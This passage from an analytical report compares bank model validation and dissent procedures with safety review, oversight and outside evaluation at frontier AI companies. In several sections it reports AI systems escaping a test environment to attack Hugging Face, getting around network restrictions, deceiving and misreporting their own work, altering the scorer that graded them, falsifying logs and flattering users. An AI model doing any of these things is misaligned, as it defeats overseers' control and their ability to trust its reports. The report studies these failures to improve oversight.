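### The case for a written answer

Defenders of organised dissent can reply that it may be valuable even if it persuades no one immediately, because it makes a named person write down why the objection is wrong. To answer the Israeli notes, for example, the head of military intelligence would have had to give his evidence that Hamas still wanted quiet, and perhaps say what would change his mind. Someone could then have compared the sergeant's message with that answer.

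A written answer also gives the person who signs it more reason to check the objection. If the objection turns out to be right, investigators can see who rejected it and why, which makes that person easier to blame. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires a decision-maker who goes against a recommendation to explain why in a memo, according to Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, a review for the NRC.

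The people Harrison interviewed inside and outside the NRC largely agreed that the agency would keep its dissent procedures even if no objection ever changed a decision, because staff should be able to express their views and get a formal response.

Bank supervisors would not accept this as effective challenge, because their definition requires it to bring about appropriate changes. An agency that doesn't mind if dissent never changes a decision also has little reason to count how often it does. But Harrison gives a better argument elsewhere in the review. A good objection helps the agency only if an employee raises it, and employees who feel badly treated, or who don't trust the process to reach the right decision, may not raise their next one. So a careful answer to a mistaken objection can be worth the effort, because it may encourage a colleague with a valid objection to raise it.

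The process takes little staff time if few people object. If a panel of three worked full time for 21 business days on each of ten objections a year, it would use 630 working days, or about three employees' work for a year. The bigger risk is that managers learn to write standard replies. The NRC's requirement that an outsider should be able to follow the reasoning helps only if outsiders sometimes read the decisions. The agency publishes summaries of them, and in 2014 it said that no other agency with a similar process did so.

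### What validators can do that dissenters cannot

A bank's validation unit partly resembles each of these arrangements. Like a devil's advocate, a validator is assigned to look for faults. Validators can build an alternative model, as a red cell writes an alternative analysis, and they make written findings that the model owner has to answer. But they can also withhold approval, whereas an intelligence chief can keep his original assessment without replying to a devil's advocate. In the small-business lending example, the bank's policy barred the launch while a serious finding was open, so the model would have stayed out of use if the owner had never replied.

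This power makes the role-playing problem less important. A developer who thinks the validator is only doing a job still has to deal with the finding or ask for an exception. The study of mortgage lending at a large European bank supports this. Everyone knew the bank's risk managers had been appointed to the task, yet defaults fell when loan officers needed their approval for riskier loans.

Validators also approve most models, so an objection from them is more informative than one from a unit that has to object to everything. They can prove themselves more often too, because a forecast of loan losses can be checked against actual losses every quarter, while Israel's devil's advocate unit might wait decades for a war that shows whether it was right.

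Intelligence agencies have good reason not to give their critics the same power. A government has to hold some view of its enemies' intentions, and blocking one assessment leaves it with an older one or none. A bank can usually wait three months for a new lending model, but it can't stop measuring interest-rate risk during a dispute, so for models already in use a validator's position is closer to a devil's advocate's. Even for new models, the power to block a launch now depends mostly on the bank's own policy, since SR 26-2 allows for a bank using a model before it is validated.

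Validators can object only to the models they review, but many of the people who see a problem work elsewhere in the bank, as some did at Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse. Banks could follow the NRC's example and let any employee file a written objection. A small panel from other departments would examine it, and the chief risk officer would have to sign a reasoned answer within a month and send it to the board's risk committee.

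## Who reviews safety inside frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Banks worry that their models' estimates may be wrong, while safety staff at AI companies worry mostly about what a model can do, such as helping someone build a weapon or hacking into computers without being asked. American law does not require outside approval of a new model, so the companies have largely decided for themselves who reviews it.

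### From test result to decision at OpenAI

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. A model has "High" capability if it makes a known route to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" capability if it creates a new one. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that might be able to teach a novice to make a known biological weapon, which would be a High capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the model would go through these steps before release:

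1. Staff run automated tests, compare the scores with levels they set in advance, and write a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has High capability. It can first ask for slower work, such as a laboratory study.
3. Staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work and what risk remains.
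4. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger protections.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.
6. A committee of the board can examine the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's advisory group has less power than a validator whose bank bars models with serious unresolved findings. The chief executive can decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI wrote that the group cannot "filibuster". The chief executive or the chief executive's designee also appoints the members and the chair for one-year terms and can reappoint the members, so a member who often objects may not get a second term. The framework does not say whether the head of the team that built a model may sit on the group. However, the members are company leaders and probably have more informal influence than a validator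 several levels below the chief risk officer.

OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except for highly sensitive details, so an employee could notice that the company had released a model against the group's advice. For major releases, OpenAI also publishes its tests and its reasons for going ahead. But it does not promise to record why the chief executive did not follow a recommendation, or to tell the public when this happens.

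OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is stronger. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that oversees the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, says that OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the committee require changes, including halting a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally asked for two delays and met no resistance.

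The campaign doubts that the committee can do this job well. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff. In September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A director can serve both boards honestly, but a committee without staff depends on the company's managers to tell it what has gone wrong.

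### Changes after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing unreleased models at the time. Most of the review under its framework starts when the company prepares to release a model or to use a significant new one internally, so an accident during testing could easily happen before the advisory group had anything to review.

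Later that month OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had assessed the most extreme risks. It divided the team's work on biological and cyber risks among other teams, according to a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports concern that this dilutes oversight. The change might help if the specialists now work beside the engineers who build the protections, just as validators inside a modelling team know more about its models. But the specialists may now answer to managers with products to launch, and OpenAI no longer has one team responsible for all of these assessments.

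OpenAI has also moved its reviews earlier. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026), staff must complete a safety review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's own employees, and another before it is released to outsiders. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use that involves tools.

The post also states that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 framework sent every covered release to the group. If "may" means that somebody else now chooses which cases the group sees, that person has considerable power, like the manager who decides which of a bank's models are too minor to validate. The wording may only mean that the group is too busy to review every step in research.

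The 2025 framework is now out of date too. In it, OpenAI promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and said it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated its new flagship model, Astra, Critical for hacking. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had not updated the framework and was improvising its safeguards.

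OpenAI acknowledged in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and paused some of its work in the meantime, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A reviewer who wants to stop a launch needs a standard that the company wrote before it had a product to sell. This weakens any argument by OpenAI that the safeguards it announced for Astra were the specification the framework called for.

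### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main safety document is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company rewrote it as Version 3.0 in February 2026 and revised it again in May. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the danger its models pose and give its reasons for continuing to develop and release them.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that these reports cover both overall risk and marginal risk, which is the danger that one company adds to what already exists. If three rivals already sell models that help hackers, a fourth adds less danger than the first did, although the overall danger may be severe. Anthropic can therefore report that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and still go ahead. If its decision depends partly on marginal risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. The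 trust is a separate body whose members choose some of Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company.

This resembles a bank's formal risk acceptance, with signatures from people senior enough to refuse. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the rival, but the framework does not require the board's approval.

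Anthropic has sometimes kept review close to research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, since superseded, committed the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided with the chief executive whether a model met the policy. Anthropic had given the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, in October 2024. He knew the models as well as anyone, but a bank supervisor would probably have asked for someone more independent of the people who built them.

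Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has used committees to review safety. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council approved the company's response when a model reached a dangerous capability. The model could go into general release only if one of these bodies accepted its safety case, a written argument that the model was safe enough.

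The table compares the bodies that review decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic. "Not stated" means that the published framework is silent.

| Question | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's board and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it report to the head of the model's development? | Not stated; the chief executive or a designee appoints it | No; it belongs to the nonprofit's board | No |
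| Can it delay a release? | Only by persuading the chief executive | Yes | Yes, if the case for going ahead depends partly on marginal risk |
| Does the company record an override? | It records the group's reasoning; whether it records the chief executive's is not stated | Managers are not supposed to be able to override it | Managers need its approval in these cases |
| Does the company publish the disagreement? | Not stated | Few details of the two delays are public | Risk Reports give the reasons for going ahead |

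### What laws and pledges require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. The law lets these companies choose their own reviewers, but they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, before deploying a new model, details of the model and its risk assessment.

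In May 2026 OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. The company can face penalties under SB 53 if it breaks this framework. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The Governance Framework contains no commitment to halt development of a Critical model, applies mostly to models that OpenAI has released, and says only that the company "may" seek outside experts' views.

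The last point is a little unfair, because the older framework also promises outside tests only when OpenAI thinks they are warranted and feasible. The newer framework also usefully requires OpenAI to document why it accepts a model's remaining risk and to describe foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. These conditions could work like an expiry date on a bank's exception, if somebody checks whether they have been met.

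SB 53 also protects some safety reviewers. A company may not punish employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a violation of the act. They can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company who have authority over them or authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors on the reports every quarter. A safety reviewer can therefore get a warning to the board without the approval of the head of model development.

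The act does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom employees can safely report. It also gives less protection to employees whose jobs do not involve these risks, although they may be the first to notice a problem.

Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should name who is responsible for managing severe risks, who supports and monitors those people, who provides assurance that the controls work, and who oversees all of this at board level. This structure resembles the three lines of defence in banks. Companies should also give staff who assess these risks enough independence and suitable incentives, and let people challenge decisions. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused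 to sign.

OpenAI's published answer to the code's questions about responsibility is fairly thin. OpenAI names the two companies that are legally responsible in the United States and the EU, gives oversight in Europe to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment. It does not name anyone who gives independent assurance. The published answer is a summary of a longer document, so OpenAI may have told European officials more.

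On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with no legal force. They pledged to maintain internal controls, make a board committee responsible for them, and work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a copy of a CNBC report. Each company can therefore choose between two different services. An auditor might check whether staff followed the company's procedures, while an evaluator might test whether the model is dangerous.

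Computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that the problem, as always, is money, because nobody has settled who will pay evaluators. A company that chooses and pays its own evaluator recreates the arrangement under which Gujarat's pollution auditors misreported their clients' emissions. Some evaluators are nonprofits with other income, which helps, but they still depend on the company for access.

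Courts may eventually put more pressure on AI companies than the accord does. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest these allegations.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. An evaluator who sees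 only the finished model is like a validator who receives only the final code.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators with access similar to that of its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving outside evaluators employee-level access, starting with METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do and had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among its criteria for evaluators, and it counts owning shares in the company as a loss of independence. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a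 TechCrunch report. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission.

OpenAI announced four assessors in November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Apollo will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

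The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo at OpenAI differ a great deal, although each sends six people.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Agreed claims, models and time periods, for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues in alignment | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others |
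| Publishing | No prior approval | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| Explaining what is missing | METR can describe the removals and say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions |

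In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but has not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's work looks like contract work for OpenAI, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which at least suggests that the firm values staying a separate company.

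The rule about conversations with staff is the most restrictive. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks during training, Apollo can publish this only after confirming it independently, for example from the logs, or after OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers may never learn what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it would be fairer if the company had to give a reason for each refusal within a fixed time.

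If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell the company before having a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report copied by HeadTopics. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

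OpenAI's firing of three people in October probably made employees more cautious. The company said they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Colleagues who cannot tell which account is true have a reason to keep quiet, as was the case after HBOS dismissed Paul Moore. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

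Anthropic has compared its use of independent researchers to regulators' practice of placing resident examiners in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks have teams of examiners and processes established over decades. The number of reviewers may matter less than he suggests. One examiner spent two to three weeks on Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate risk, and six people working full time could do much better.

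The bigger difference is that bank examiners have authority from the state. They can demand changes, and they stay whether or not the bank likes them. The rights that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced cover access and publication, but do not let an evaluator stop a release. METR can warn the public that a model is dangerous, which may embarrass Anthropic into waiting, but the company still decides. Because Anthropic invited METR voluntarily, it can presumably end the arrangement, and METR has to weigh that each time it publishes something unwelcome.

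## What effective challenge would require of AI companies' reviewers

METR and the other outside evaluators can't stop a release, so whether their warnings change anything depends on people inside the company. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a monograph on AI in finance, describes model risk management as a discipline for any institution that delegates important decisions to models and has to bear the consequences of their errors. It argues that effective challenge is worthless if competence, incentive or influence is missing.

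AI companies fit this description only partly, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. A bank that misjudges borrowers loses its own money, so it has some reason to listen to its validators even when no supervisor is watching. An AI company has less reason to listen to its reviewers, so it probably needs the three conditions more than a bank does.

A director or an embedded evaluator could check the following requirements without publishing technical secrets.

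| Condition | Requirement | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Reviewers can design and run their own tests | How many tests in the last review came from reviewers, not developers? |
| Competence | They have enough computing power | How many of their requests did the company refuse or postpone? |
| Competence | They get the unreleased model in time | How many days passed between access and the planned launch? |
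| Incentives | Nobody who builds models sets their pay or promotion | Who signed their last appraisals? |
| Incentives | Their wealth does not depend on releases | How many shares does each reviewer own? |
| Influence | They can delay a model | When did they last do so, and for how long? |
| Influence | Executives explain overrides in writing | Who signed the last one, and did they sign before the release? |
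| Influence | They can reach the board | When did they last meet directors without executives present? |

### Expertise, computing power and time

Reviewers need to know how a company's own tests can mislead it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes several ways this can happen. Developers may not test for a particular capability, and laboratory results may be poor predictors of how a model behaves in real use. The people who build a model often run the tests during its training, and they want to release it. Most tests also record what a model does without showing why, so a model that could recognise a test might pass by behaving well only while being tested.

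Schuett suggests that auditors try to predict later test results from earlier ones. A company could also use such predictions to assess its reviewers. If the reviewers' predictions before launch of how often a model would break its instructions proved more accurate than the developers', the company would have evidence of the reviewers' competence.

Rare behaviour takes a lot of computing power to find. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, reviewers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With 300 attempts, the chance is only 26 per cent. Reviewers should have a separate computing budget, because they will probably struggle to get computers just before a launch if they have to borrow them from the team training the next model. Monitoring a model in use also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored work uses, according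 to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Reviewers need access to more than the finished model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outside auditors need to see the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power and the records of decisions, and to interview staff. Internal reviewers need at least as much access. They should also test the version the company intends to release, since further training can change a model's behaviour.

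Having enough time for review may be the hardest of these requirements to meet. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that companies publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company finishes a model every 12 weeks and has one review team, which needs 16 weeks per model. The team would finish reviewing the first model 16 weeks after it was ready, and the fourth 28 weeks after. A second team would stop the backlog growing, but each review would still finish 16 weeks after the model was ready unless reviewers started work during training.

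Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a long review can be poor and a short one excellent, so they treat the two times only as a warning sign. They also propose that the company state in advance which checks it must complete before training or releasing the next model. This seems more useful than the times, because it gives reviewers a rule to cite when a launch date approaches.

### Pay, promotion and shares

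In the model of the validator's decision, an employee weighs the trouble of a quarrel now against the chance of blame later. An employee who speaks up can risk much more money in shares at an AI company than in a bonus at a bank.

Suppose a safety reviewer owns $3 million of the company's shares, and delaying a model's release by two months would lower their value by 2 per cent, or $60,000. Releasing the model on time would add a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that halves the share price, an expected loss of $15,000. The reviewer can therefore expect to be $45,000 better off by keeping quiet, and would gain financially from a delay only if releasing on time added more than a 4 per cent chance of disaster. If the disaster would also do $10 billion of harm to the public, the expected harm is $100 million, but this doesn't affect the reviewer's financial incentive.

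Conscience may matter more to the reviewer than money, and $45,000 is a small part of $3 million. But the shares give every reviewer an incentive in the same direction, and that incentive may grow as a stock market listing approaches. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct equity in a company they audit, but acknowledge that many experts on frontier AI hold such equity. Anthropic already treats owning shares as a loss of independence when it chooses outside evaluators, and the same reasoning applies to its own reviewers. A company could pay reviewers in cash and exchange their existing shares for a fixed sum. Employees who expect the share price to rise would want extra compensation, but only a small group would need it.

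Rosenbacke and colleagues think that the pay and promotion of a person who challenges a decision should not depend on the decision going through. They would publish the decision-maker's name but give the challengers' names only to an independent supervisor, so that junior staff could object without being penalized. Secrecy offers limited protection in a small team, where colleagues can usually guess who objected. AI reviewers therefore also need the protections that suit bank validators, such as a waiting period before they join a team whose models they have reviewed.

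### Delays, written overrides and the board

A company can describe a reviewer's power to stop a model without ever letting anyone use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every account of such a power to include a named person, a starting date, a number that outsiders can check, and evidence that someone has used or tested the power under independent observation. They would rather a company say honestly that it has not yet stopped anything than describe its process.

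The number of models stopped is as hard to interpret as a bank's rejection rate. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative measure is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop anything. A company could inflate that figure by counting trivial changes, so it would also need to publish some of the cases.

An override should name the executive who went ahead and give reasons that answer the reviewer's objection. The executive should sign before the release, because it is too easy to find reasons after a successful launch. If a release later causes harm, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose judging whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence at the time. Executives who expected punishment for every bad outcome might refuse to release anything uncertain, however useful.

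Reviewers also need to be able to report to the board without going through the chief executive. Otherwise a board committee such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may never hear about a disagreement that would justify halting a release.

All these powers have to cover training and testing too, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI has since added alignment checks that can block a model such as Astra from internal use.

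### Three decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI has published enough about three decisions to compare them.

| Decision | Who objected | Evidence | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers | Their impressions of the model | OpenAI; no person named |
| Pause training, summer 2026 | No reviewer named | The attack on Hugging Face, then signs that Astra might be dangerous | OpenAI; no person named |
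| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The safety team | Internal alignment tests | OpenAI; no person named |

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's candid account of the mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreement, and OpenAI believes that the new reward, along with other changes, weakened the one that had kept flattery in check.

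The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not specifically report flattery. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but no pre-launch test measured it. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

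The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and user trials overrule its testers. The user trial was almost no evidence against this flaw, because a flattering model will naturally do well when users are asked whether they like it. The testers' vague feeling was weak evidence too, and a company that delayed every model that felt slightly wrong would release very little. But someone with the power to delay the launch for a week could have asked the testers what bothered them and built a test for it. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is only people's impressions.

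OpenAI's pause in 2026 followed an attack, so it shows little about whether reviewers can stop a model on their own evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated took part in the attack, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped many experiments in which models could run code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In early August it told Axios that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking capabilities in Astra, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

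An earlier event was a better test of challenge. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a brief by a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, report that engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The engineers were competent enough to find the traffic, but apparently nobody had to explain it by a deadline.

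Under a new OpenAI rule, if the company's monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 September an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, the teams were roughly two hours late. A company could measure its response time in advance by raising false alarms without notice.

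OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is the best evidence that its reviewers have influence. Internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do, and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

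The model had improved in other ways, such as being less likely to give up on a difficult task, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. A product manager could easily have argued that this mattered more to customers. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI instead accepted the safety team's evidence and planned to investigate what had gone wrong.

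OpenAI's decision to shelve the new version of Astra may be weak evidence of its safety team's influence. The company was already under scrutiny after the summer's incidents, and it still had the earlier Astra to sell, so shelving the new version cost less than usual. It is also unclear whether anyone senior wanted to go ahead. A safety team shows more influence when it persuades a reluctant chief executive than when the chief executive already agrees.

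OpenAI's framework gives the final decision on dangerous capabilities to the chief executive or a delegate, who may have decided in the two later cases. But the flattering update was not a danger of that kind, and in its accounts of that update and of the pause, OpenAI attributes the decisions only to "we". If OpenAI had named a decision-maker each time, outsiders could at least compare that person's judgement with the results.

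### When a company's own models do the rating

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic argued that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI research, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings behind these figures.

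Anthropic had a reason to look for an alternative to asking its staff. METR reviewed one of the company's risk reports in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and doubted the staff surveys, because its earlier research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to similar ones. METR also thought the report's argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. An index that tracks partial automation helps with the second problem, and a model can read far more work records than a person can.

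A model that rates another model's work may share that model's blind spots, and a company may replace the rater with a newer model between measurements. Suppose Claude led 100 of 1,000 tasks in both February and August. The February rater recognises 90 of these and wrongly credits Claude with 9 others, so the reported share is 9.9 per cent. The August rater also recognises 90 but wrongly credits Claude with 90 others, so the reported share is 18 per cent. The reported share has nearly doubled, although Claude's real share is still 10 per cent.

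If Anthropic changed raters, that could explain part of the rise it reported, but probably not all of it, because the new rater would have had to wrongly credit Claude with about a quarter of all the tasks. Anthropic could check by running the August rater on February's tasks. It could measure errors that both raters share by asking people to rate a random sample without seeing the models' answers.

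A company also has an interest in the result. A high figure helps advertise the product, while a low one may let the company postpone safety measures it has promised to adopt when research becomes more automated. People who benefit from either result should therefore not write the rating instructions, and METR or another outsider should be able to rate a sample again.

Records of an agent's work also need protection. In July, OpenAI's agents altered the scorer that graded them and falsified their own activity logs, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. They recommend that a separate system record what an agent does. Otherwise, even an honest rating model could base its ratings on false evidence.

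### Proposals that borrow from banking

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI company could divide duties the way banks do. Research leads and product managers would form the first line and be responsible for the risks of their own projects. Risk, legal and compliance staff would form the second, with a chief risk officer accountable for the whole process. An internal audit team would form the third and report to the board.

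Schuett advises companies not to simply give second-line duties to their existing safety, ethics or policy teams, because those teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. He places the chief scientific officer at the top of the first line. By that standard, Anthropic's chief science officer was the wrong choice as Responsible Scaling Officer.

He also repeats the main criticisms from banking, which are that second-line staff may be too close to the people who make the profits or lack the skill to challenge them, and that when several people are in charge, each may assume another is responsible. He found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk. In a 2015 survey, 75 per cent of internal auditors said their organisations used the three lines model, but its popularity is weak evidence that it works. Credit Suisse's risk staff and internal auditors did not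 prevent the Archegos loss.

Schuett's case for internal audit is more persuasive, because an internal auditor tells the board whether to trust the method behind the chief risk officer's estimate of the risks. Auditors could sit in on discussions of test results, challenge convenient interpretations and receive reports from whistleblowers. Before the GPT-4o update, for example, an auditor might have asked why no test measured a fault that staff were already discussing.

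Few AI companies have made strong written commitments to internal audit or to a board committee responsible for AI risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies. Seven scored zero for internal audit, and the highest score was Microsoft's, at 50 per cent. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25 per cent for a board committee. These scores measure what companies put in writing, so some may do more than they promise. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds that most assurance work still covers narrow technical areas.

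Brundage and colleagues focus on outside auditors, who would examine a whole company, including how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance, ranging from the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The lowest level corresponds to the best current practice, and the second is their near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two are not yet feasible.

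Two of the report's recommendations would also have helped some of the banks' reviewers. Audit conclusions would lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, and standard contract terms would stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor. The report also proposes a body to inspect the auditors, like the one that oversees accountancy firms in the United States. Several of the report's contributors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they might benefit from more auditing, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully but not to reject it.

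Rosenbacke and colleagues make the most far-reaching proposal. They want evaluators inside AI companies to become supervisors, with money from a common fund and a written procedure for taking concerns to the board and then to an independent body. Supervisors could stop actions on a short published list, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents work outside an isolated environment. They draw the design from other industries and acknowledge that their theories do not establish that it would work.

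### Objections to the bank comparison

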